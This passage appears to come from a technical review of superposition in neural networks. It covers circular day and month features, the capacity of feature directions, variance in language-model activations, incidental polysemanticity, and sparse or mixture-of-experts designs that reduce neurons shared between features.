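Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features share a subspace. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share one merely because texts seldom discuss both. The days of the week might share one because their order matters, and their arrangement would then carry information. Treating each day as a separate direction would miss part of what the network represents.

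*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature with several coordinates should count as a single feature, which it calls irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, as might happen with the latitude and longitude of a place, or if it is a mixture of parts that are never active together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. Because real data rarely meets the definition exactly, the paper measures degrees of reducibility.

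They searched for such features by grouping the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned by similar orientation, then reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

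Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral solved 31 of 49 and Llama 29, and both did much better with months. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for that word, so the plane contained most of what the model needed from the starting day. GPT-2 had the circles too, but solved only 8 of the 49 problems.

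Capacity can't be used to distinguish a multidimensional feature from unrelated features that share dimensions. Seven evenly spaced directions of length 1 in a plane each have a capacity of 2/7, whether they represent seven unrelated features or seven values of one two-dimensional feature. If the directions represent days of the week, the overlap between Monday and Tuesday is interference if the days are unrelated features, but reflects their order in the week if they are values of one feature. Shi and colleagues point out that correlations in the data can also produce circular arrangements, so a circle alone doesn't establish that the network uses it in its calculations.

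It is also unclear whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation toward the previous and next day, which suggested a continuous representation of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

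Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in an early layer and measured the effect on the output. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the activation usually stayed in line with one of them and moved toward the centre. The researchers conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states, or spokes, than as a continuous ring. Part of the pattern in the output came from the model's scores for the weekday names. Days are also discrete, so colours or quantities might behave differently. The result weakens the case for a continuous variable but doesn't undermine the finding that models use the plane as a whole.

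Other studies have reported helices for numbers and curved arrangements for colours, places and dates. Researchers do not yet know how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether this was because such features are rare, because most have more than two dimensions, or because their method misses them.

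## Whether sharing leaves part of the space unused

Each feature in a pentagon has two fifths of a dimension, and in a crowded layer a feature may have less than a hundredth. Such small fractions can naturally suggest that packing less important features together leaves part of the layer's space underused. "Underused" could mean that some dimensions are partly empty, that the layer has room for more directions, that it could enter many more states than it does, or that its activations hardly vary along most directions.

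### Adding up the capacities

Capacity is the obvious measure to start with, because it expresses each feature's share of the space in dimensions. The proof that the capacities add up to at most m uses the leverage score,

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺wᵢ

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions that the matrix doesn't send to zero. The short version by Ivanov and colleagues is easiest to follow if we place the axes along the eigenvectors of WWᵀ. Let aᵣ be the coordinate of wᵢ on axis r, and λᵣ the eigenvalue for that axis. Then

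‖wᵢ‖² = Σ aᵣ²

Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = Σ λᵣaᵣ²

ℓᵢ = Σ aᵣ²/λᵣ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ aᵣ²)² is at most (Σ λᵣaᵣ²)(Σ aᵣ²/λᵣ). Dividing both sides by Σ λᵣaᵣ² gives Cᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ.

We can sum the leverage scores one axis at a time. The eigenvalue λᵣ is the sum of all the features' squared coordinates on axis r, so dividing each square by λᵣ gives shares that add up to 1. Each axis with a nonzero eigenvalue contributes 1, so the scores add up to the number of such axes, which is the rank of W and is at most m.

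The two features 60 degrees apart in a plane show how a layer can use less than its full capacity. Each feature has a leverage score of 1 but a capacity of only 0.8, so the capacities add up to 1.6 out of a possible 2. Both dimensions are in use, with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. The missing 0.4 comes from an overlap that perpendicular directions would have avoided. Scherlis and colleagues considered defining capacity as the leverage score, but then almost any set of directions, including random ones, would count as filling the space.

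Training should use the whole budget if extra capacity always lowers the loss, because any remainder could go to a feature that has less than a full dimension. But this condition can fail when overlap between features is useful. Every overlap reduces capacity because the formula squares the dot products, even though overlaps between related words improved reconstruction in the text model of Prieto and colleagues. A layer trained on correlated features might therefore do best with some capacity unused.

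### What trained toy models do

Ivanov and colleagues measured total capacity in 3,200 trained ReLU toy models, each with 1,024 equally important features. They trained two models for each combination of 32 widths (16 to 512 dimensions) and 50 sparsity levels (0 to 99%). The capacities added up to approximately m across the whole set, falling slightly short at high sparsity. The shortfall came from features spread over axes with different eigenvalues, not from empty dimensions, since W still had full rank there.

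A total close to m is easier to reach than it may seem. If a feature is spread over axes whose eigenvalues range from λ₋ to λ₊, its capacity falls below its leverage score by at most the fraction

((λ₊ − λ₋)/(λ₊ + λ₋))²

For eigenvalues that differ by 10%, this is about 0.2%. A layer therefore needs only roughly even directions to be nearly full, not exact triangles or pentagons.

If N directions of length 1 point at random in m dimensions, their capacities add up to about N/(N + m − 1) of the maximum. With 1,024 features, that is about 99% in 16 dimensions but only 67% in 512. The narrowest models would have looked almost full even without training, so the wider ones are better evidence that training fills the space.

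When 1,024 features share 16 dimensions, together they use almost all of the space, though the average feature has only 1/64 of a dimension. This crowding is unavoidable if the layer stores all the features. Shi and colleagues show that for N features in m dimensions, with directions of length 1, the squared dot products between different features add up to at least N(N − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. Here that is 63 per feature.

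These runs don't test features of unequal importance. The main evidence for that case is the quadratic model. No one has measured the total capacity in a language model. Features also don't have to share dimensions to fill a layer. If 512 features each had their own dimension and the layer didn't represent the other 512, the capacities would still add up to 512.

### Room for more directions

A saturated layer can still represent more features if the existing ones get less capacity. The number of possible directions is hardly a constraint. Two random directions in m dimensions have a dot product larger than ε in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−mε²/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, we can find N directions with no dot product above ε in absolute value if N is less than exp(mε²/4).

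For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.2, which allows directions to be up to about 12 degrees from perpendicular, this gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ directions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares that figure. Any plausible set of features would use only a tiny fraction of these directions.

But far fewer features can be active at once. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping every pair of directions nearly perpendicular doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the features from a sum of many directions. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how many dimensions are enough for the simple readout wᵢ · h. Suppose that the N directions are random, that E features are active with values no larger than 1, and that there is no other noise. Every readout is then within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if

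m ≥ (2E/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

With 4,096 dimensions, a million features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, up to 26 features can be active together. With a billion features, the number is 19. Storing a thousand times as many features therefore reduces the number that can be active together by only about a quarter. The bound is conservative, so the true limits are somewhat higher. It applies to any one set of active features chosen independently of the directions. A guarantee for every possible set is much more demanding.

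The layer therefore reaches its limit on how many features can be active at once long before it runs out of directions. This is why the narrow toy models of Guo and colleagues could drop features while many nearly perpendicular directions were still unused.

### Distinguishable states

Another way to measure space is to count how many different activation vectors a later layer could tell apart. With unlimited precision, even one coordinate could take infinitely many values. Shi and colleagues therefore assume that each coordinate lies between −R and R, and that two values are distinguishable only if they differ by at least δ. A layer with m dimensions then has at most

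(1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ

distinguishable states. This limit depends only on the range, the precision and the number of coordinates, so no arrangement of the feature directions can change it.

For R = 1 and δ = 0.01, each coordinate has 201 possible values and can hold about 7.65 bits. If 10,000 independent on/off features are each active on 0.5% of inputs, about 50 are active at a time. Recording which ones are active takes 454 bits on average, or about 60 coordinates. The toy models of Guo and colleagues had the same numbers of stored and active features, and those with 350-dimensional layers stored every feature. At the assumed precision, 350 coordinates could hold about 2,700 bits, so the pattern of active features would need only about a sixth of that capacity.

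A different code could use more of the space. Vompa mentions storing each active feature's index number along with its value, as a computer's memory would. The required width would then be proportional to the number of active features, regardless of how many features exist. But a small error in an index number would replace one feature with an unrelated one, whereas a small error in an ordinary activation vector changes the readouts only slightly. Such jumps also make the code difficult to learn by gradient descent.

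Giving each feature its own dimension would leave even more of the states unused. If 350 of the 10,000 features each had a dimension and the layer dropped the rest, each coordinate would be zero on 99.5% of inputs, so the layer would carry an average of only 16 bits per input about the features. A layer that shares its dimensions carries 454 bits if all the features can still be recovered.

### Uneven activations in language models

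In a transformer, each layer reads from the residual stream, a running total of vectors, and adds its own output to it. Activations in this stream often vary much more along some directions than others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements on 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The direction with the most variance accounted for 5% of the total in the token embeddings, about 93% in layers 3 to 5, and 64% in the last layer. In untrained copies of the model, the top direction accounted for only 4 to 5% at every layer, so training produces the unevenness.

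After the model's final normalisation, which rescales each activation vector, the figure fell to 6%. Much of the variance before this step probably came from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on certain tokens. A few enormous vectors can dominate the variance even if the rest are spread quite evenly.

Researchers summarise this unevenness in different ways. If λᵣ is now the variance along principal direction r, the participation ratio is

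(Σ λᵣ)² / Σ λᵣ²

which equals 1 when one direction has all the variance and m when all directions have equal amounts. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found ratios of 1.4 and 1.17 at the final layers of the small and medium versions of GPT-2. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) instead uses effective rank. This takes the singular values of a matrix of activations, divides them by their sum to get shares pᵣ, and computes exp(−Σ pᵣ log pᵣ).

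The two summaries can give very different numbers. Suppose one direction has 90% of the variance and 99 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 1.2, but the effective rank of the same centred activations is about 59, because it is computed from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances and so less unequal. A statement that a layer "uses only a few dimensions" therefore means little unless the formula is given.

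Removing the low-variance directions is a more direct test of whether the model uses them. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only eight dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, gave a perplexity of 3,441. The dimensions that held the remaining 5% or so therefore contained much of the information the model needed for prediction.

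*Variance Is Not Importance* explains this by defining a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and reports that sensitivity is roughly the same in all directions. But then importance would be as concentrated as variance, which contradicts the result. A finding in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* explains the result better. Moving activations along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output only about a fifth as much as moving them along random directions, so the model seems relatively insensitive to its largest variations.

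Rare features also have low variance because they are rare. An on/off feature that is active on one input in a thousand and has a direction of length 1 adds a variance of only about 0.001 along that direction, however much the feature matters when it appears. Capacity does not depend on these differences in frequency. Two features with perpendicular directions and variances of 100 and 1 fill two dimensions by that measure, but their participation ratio is 1.02.

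*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examined what single layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream on 4,096 tokens of text. A layer's contributions were concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The remaining dimensions aren't necessarily empty, because other layers can write to them.

### Counting features by entropy

If the feature directions are unknown, researchers have to estimate how many features a layer holds. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer and added up the activation of each learned feature over many inputs. If feature i accounts for a fraction qᵢ of the total activation, the effective number of features is

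F = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Two equally active features count as 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the activation and the other for 10%, they count as 1.4. Dividing this effective count, F, by the number of neurons gives the effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as superposition, while a value below 1 suggests that the layer has spare neurons.

In a test of the method on 100 toy models that each stored up to 20 features in five neurons, estimates from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the models' known weights.

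Some small transformers had more dimensions than they needed. One, compiled from a human-written program into network weights, reversed short sequences and had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. As Bereska and colleagues compressed it, the number of features per neuron rose from about 0.3 to 1. Further compression made the model worse without raising the number above 1. They suggest that features in such a task are active too often to share dimensions successfully.

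Bereska and colleagues also used the count to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference between features makes networks vulnerable to such inputs. If so, adversarial training should reduce the number of features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues found that it could raise or lower the number, depending on task difficulty and network size.

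In image classifiers with two classes, the number of effective features rose by up to 100%. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the later ones gained up to four times as many. The gains in later layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

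The gains suggest that ordinary training had not used all the room in the wider networks. However, some networks gained features under mild adversarial training and lost them when it was stronger, and some networks with two classes had fewer features than those with three. Bereska and colleagues could not explain these exceptions.

The results also depend on the fitted autoencoder. In a test on networks with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as the autoencoder was given more directions, but only if the penalty on its activations was strong enough. With a weak penalty the count kept rising, probably because the autoencoder split single features into several. A very strong penalty suppressed the features. For one layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues report a count of 5,600 in one part of their paper and 10,000 in another. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under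 identical settings, not as a literal number of features.

The count also doesn't depend on which features occur together. Three equally active features count as 3 whether they always appear together or never do. But three features arranged as a triangle in two dimensions can be stored without error if only one is active at a time. If the autoencoder has found the right features, a value above 1 therefore shows that they must share dimensions, but it doesn't show how much error the sharing causes.

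The evidence supports underuse in two limited senses. Layers leave most of the nearly perpendicular directions unused, and probably most of their distinguishable states, though sharing leaves less unused in both senses than giving each feature its own dimension would. Measured by capacity, the toy models are almost full. In language models, low variance is poor evidence of empty space. The clearest case of spare dimensions is the sequence-reversal model, whose compiler gave it more dimensions than the task required.

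## Sharing that is not forced, and training that reduces it

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them to give each feature its own. One cause is rotation, as when two features' directions are perpendicular but lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause, called incidental polysemanticity. The random initial weights happen to favour the same neuron for two unrelated features, and training keeps both features there although other neurons are free.

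### How two features end up on one neuron

An online report of the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process with a variant of the ReLU toy model. The model has N features and at least as many neurons, m, and it has no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss includes a penalty on the size of the activations, known as L1 regularisation:

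L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁]

The inner sum runs over all features other than i, ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

At first, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. If we ignore interference and constant factors, a weight of size |w| grows at the rate (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|w| and shrinks at the rate λ. It therefore survives only if it is larger than

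λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

Weights whose absolute value is above a threshold grow, and the rest shrink to zero. As the length of the feature's direction approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until the feature has a weight on only one neuron. This is usually the neuron where its weight had the largest absolute value before training.

Any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU removes the interference. The loss, including the penalty, is then exactly the same as if the features were on separate neurons, so training does not separate them.

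There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each has a chance of 1/(2m) of ending up like this. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

N² / (4m)

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. The researchers trained models across this range of widths and found that the number fell in proportion to 1/m, with a constant close to the predicted one quarter. Adding neurons therefore reduces polysemanticity slowly. A layer of 256 neurons already has enough for one per feature, but the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature.

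Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that few networks are trained with this penalty, but they found that noise in the neurons' activations can have the same effect. A more serious objection, from a commenter on the online report, is that features in this model never occur together. If they did, an opposite pair would lose both values, and the commenter expected polysemanticity to fall, perhaps to zero. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should vary how often they do in the model.

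Occasional co-occurrence might not separate two features that already share a neuron. Suppose one of them gains a small weight δ on a free neuron. When both features are active, this improves the output by an amount proportional to δ², but the penalty rises in proportion to δ. For small δ, the added penalty outweighs the improvement, so training would tend to remove the new weight. Co-occurrence would have to act before the features settle on a neuron.

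The online report suggests separating such features after training by duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps. Each copy might then take over one feature, but the researchers had not tried this.

### How much each cause contributes

Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from a shortage of neurons, from rotation or from chance. All three make a neuron respond to unrelated features, so its responses alone can't be used to tell them apart. Shi and colleagues call for separate tests of whether the feature directions overlap and whether a decoder can recover the features, but both tests require knowing the features. Retraining the network from different random weights wouldn't reliably separate the causes either. Chance collisions would involve different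 features each time, but so might forced sharing, since a shortage of neurons doesn't fully determine which features share.

Ambiguous words can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* points out that earlier work on the causes of polysemanticity did not check for ambiguous words.

Experiments that change how a network is trained provide indirect evidence about why features share dimensions. If the sharing comes from chance, training the network differently should reduce it without raising the loss or requiring more neurons, whereas at least one of these should happen if the sharing comes from a scarcity of dimensions.

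### Early attempts

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn and colleagues found that training could end in a mostly monosemantic solution or a polysemantic one with a similar loss, depending on the path it took. The monosemantic solutions tended to have moderately negative biases, and the researchers obtained more such solutions by steering the biases in that direction. Wider layers also made the models more monosemantic, but required more computation. Sparser features made the models more monosemantic too, whereas in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, sparsity encouraged sharing. The effect of sparsity on neurons therefore depends on the task and the architecture.

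In the same year, Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic tried a different activation function, the softmax linear unit, in language models. It multiplies each neuron's input xₖ by

exp(xₖ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

which is near 1 for a neuron whose input is far above the others and near 0 for the rest. In a layer of four neurons, an input of 4 to one neuron and 0 to the others comes out at about 3.8. If the same signal is spread equally over two neurons, at about 2.8 each, it comes out at 1.3 each, so it loses about half its size. This encourages the network to put each feature on a single neuron.

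In blind tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from about 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. However, the models performed well only with an extra normalisation step after the activation function. This step rescales the activations, so it can restore signals that the softmax has shrunk. The researchers concluded that some features probably remained spread over many neurons at low activations, where people examining the neurons would miss them.

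In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave a reason why making activations sparse doesn't remove polysemanticity. Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token. This loss can be lower when a neuron is ambiguous, even if its features never occur together. Suppose four equally common contexts each have a different next token, and the model has one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron is on in just one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the average loss is 0.69. Bricken and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders to look for features in a network after it was trained, without changing the network.

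Later researchers returned to changing the network itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) classifies several such methods, including training with sparse features, sparse weights or sparse attention, as interpretability by design.

### Sharing depends on how errors count

Networks can share neurons among features when computing with them as well as when storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. As the features became sparser, a few highly polysemantic neurons appeared and handled the least important features, while the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. The number of polysemantic neurons grew with sparsity until, at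 high sparsity, every neuron was polysemantic.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, studied a similar task in which all features are equally important. Their network has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features using 50 ReLU neurons. Each feature is active on 2% of inputs, with a value between −1 and 1. When trained with squared error, the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the others. When trained with the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well.

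A smaller case shows why the exponent matters. Let one neuron serve two features, and let exactly one of them be active, with value 1. If the neuron serves only one feature, the output is perfect half the time and wrong by 1 the other half. If it responds to both, the network cannot tell which is active, and its best output is ½ for each. The average losses are:

| Loss | One feature served | Neuron shared |
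|---|---|---|
| Error squared | 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| Error to the fourth power | 1/2 | 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8 |

With an exponent of q, sharing gives a loss of 2^(1−q), which is one half at q = 2 and lower for any larger q. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 in the full network, and all of them produced the shared solution.

The example also shows why squared error did so little to encourage sharing here, although it produced sharing in the storage models. Those models have a ReLU at the output, which removes negative interference. This network's output is a weighted sum of its neurons with no ReLU after it, so any interference remains.

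The shared solution is more precise than one that assigns two features to each neuron. Each feature strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Because the sets overlap only slightly, the output weights can identify the active feature from which neurons are active. To check this, the researchers moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of another. For every pair of features with sets of the same size, the network's largest output was then for the second feature. The overlap still causes errors, since the network systematically underestimates active features to limit false signals for the inactive ones.

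A network that computes half the features perfectly and ignores the rest has about 28 times the loss of the trained network when loss is measured by the fourth power of the error. Sharing therefore helps under that loss, and penalising large errors more heavily makes neurons more polysemantic. The researchers also built networks in which they assigned each feature an artificial set of five neurons and used only three adjustable numbers for the weights. These networks came within about 12% of the trained network's loss, so it matters little which features share a neuron as long as the sets overlap evenly.

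### More neurons, the same number of weights

If crowding causes interference, spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons should reduce it. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on logical formulas made of clauses. Each clause is true when all four of its inputs are true, and the formula is true when at least one clause is. No input appears in more than one clause, so each clause can count as a feature.

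They trained a network with eight neurons on eight clauses. They then split each neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and removed small weights until the network had as many nonzero weights as before. After further training, the original network had an accuracy of 78.7%, while the split network reached 99.4% if the split kept each clause's inputs together and 88.7% if it divided them at random. Random splitting also makes it much less likely that one neuron receives all the inputs of two different clauses, but it would leave about four in ten clauses with no neuron connected to all four of their inputs, which may explain the smaller gain.

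Kong and colleagues also measured capacity in networks that started with eight neurons. With eight clauses, total capacity averaged 3.9 before splitting and about 7 afterwards, whether the splitting was clause-based or random. With 32 clauses, it rose from 7.7 to 16.9 with clause-based splitting and to 13.8 with random splitting. The average cosine similarity between neurons' weights also fell by about half or more in most of these comparisons.

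They interpret the gains as relief from crowding. That fits the case with 32 clauses, where the original total was close to the maximum of 8 for eight neurons. It fits the case with eight clauses less well, because eight neurons are enough for that task. A true input has a value of at least 3 and a false one at most 0.5, so four true inputs sum to at least 12, while three true and one false sum to at most 11. A neuron with a threshold between 11 and 12 can therefore detect one clause, and eight such neurons solve the task perfectly. Training did not find this solution and left about half of the possible capacity unused, so the sharing looks more like something training failed to undo than something forced by a lack of capacity.

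The method also improved image classifiers, mainly narrow ones. The researchers trained a small classifier on features that CLIP, an existing vision model, had extracted from images in 100 categories:

| Neurons before splitting | Original accuracy | After random splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The gains shrink with width, as expected if crowding were the problem. But a split network also has more ReLUs, so it can compute more complicated functions even if interference stays the same. Kong and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing it with a network that had the same number of neurons and nonzero weights but let the halves of a neuron share inputs. That network generally did worse. They did not test transformers, and they note that the method saves time in practice only if the hardware handles sparse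 weights well.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a stronger version of the idea to small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons.

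To test whether sparsity separated the model's functions, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. What remained of the sparse models was about one-sixteenth the size of what remained of ordinary models with the same overall loss. For the quotation mark task, the remaining part had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, and another indicated whether it was single or double. A later attention component copied that information to the end of the string.

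Only some of the remaining neurons and channels were monosemantic on the whole training distribution. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little sharing may help a model even under these conditions, or that their models, with thousands of units per layer, were still too narrow.

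The separation greatly reduces performance. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero raised the loss. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models to match the ability of the best language models. As a possible way around this, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the activations of the two. In a preliminary result, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark.

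*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of neurons. The researchers compared two sparse models, one trained on code and one on simple stories, with ordinary models. They could interpret a substantial fraction of the sparse models' nonzero weights individually, but could not do so for the ordinary models.

### Mixtures of experts

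In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary ones. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, so the model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. This design is now common among large language models, so any reduction in superposition would come without special training.

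Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. They compared an ordinary model with models that divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The capacities added up to approximately the number of dimensions in both kinds of model, so the experts did not leave space empty. The ordinary model had a lower loss because it stored more features, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Since the total number of dimensions was the same in this comparison, the experts reduced sharing mainly by storing fewer features.

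Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured how well a classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from a few neurons in 12 trained language models. In mixture-of-experts models, the classifier often did almost as well with one neuron as with many, but in ordinary models it did much worse with one. The difference between the two types was larger when the mixture-of-experts model used a smaller fraction of its experts for each token. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven billion.

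These results support the prediction, but the method favours mixture-of-experts models. For those models, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens sent to it, which the router had already partly sorted. They also reported the best result from any layer and any expert, which gave these models more chances to contain a good neuron. A neuron that detects one concept well may still respond to others that were rare in the test data. A fairer comparison would count everything that activates each neuron, over all the text the model processes.

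## What neurons, probes and steering vectors pick up when features share

Few networks in use were trained to keep features in separate dimensions, so researchers have to interpret layers in which features share dimensions. They look at the inputs that activate a neuron, train a probe to predict a property from the activations, or change the activations and see how the output changes. How well any of these methods isolates a feature depends largely on the feature's capacity.

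### Capacity as linear readability

Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ

where the sum runs over the other features. The covariance of this readout with xᵢ is ‖wᵢ‖², because the other features are uncorrelated with xᵢ. The variance of the readout is the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features, including i itself. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the two variances, which is

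‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = Cᵢ

Scherlis and colleagues derive this identity in an appendix. It means that if a feature has 0.4 of a dimension, its rescaled readout explains 40% of its variance. In the pentagon, the unscaled readout has an average squared error of 1.5 times the feature's variance, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Multiplying the readout by 2/5 lowers the error to 0.6 times the variance.

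The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the feature's own direction. Linear regression uses (WWᵀ)⁺wᵢ, and the share of the feature's variance this explains is the leverage score. Scherlis and colleagues suspected this but had not checked it; it follows from the standard regression formula. For the two features 60 degrees apart, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87), the best direction for reading feature 1 is (1, −0.58). Its dot product is 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₂, so it recovers feature 1 exactly, although the feature's capacity is only 0.8.

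*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to the activations, from its probe vector, which reads the feature back. The representation vectors of different features can be highly correlated, as long as each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors.

In a saturated layer, capacity equals the leverage score, so no linear readout recovers a feature better than the feature's own direction does. In any layer, the leverage scores add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. Linear probes for 10,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance in 1,000 dimensions can therefore explain at most 10% of each feature's variance on average, however training arranges the directions.

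The earlier example with five features in two dimensions was saturated. If we train linear probes on the two neurons' values before squaring, they explain these shares of the variance:

| Importance | Capacity | Variance a linear probe explains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 1/6 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

Features that mattered less in training are harder for a linear probe to read, so researchers who rely on linear probes will tend to miss features that the network uses only a little or only occasionally.

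This exact match between capacity and readability requires equal variances. Suppose two independent on/off features form an opposite pair, and one is active on 20% of inputs and the other on 1%. Each has a capacity of one half, but the common feature causes nearly all the variation in h, so the best linear readout explains 94% of its variance and only 6% of the rare feature's. Correlation can have the reverse effect, as with the two features that always occur together.

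### Short descriptions of neurons

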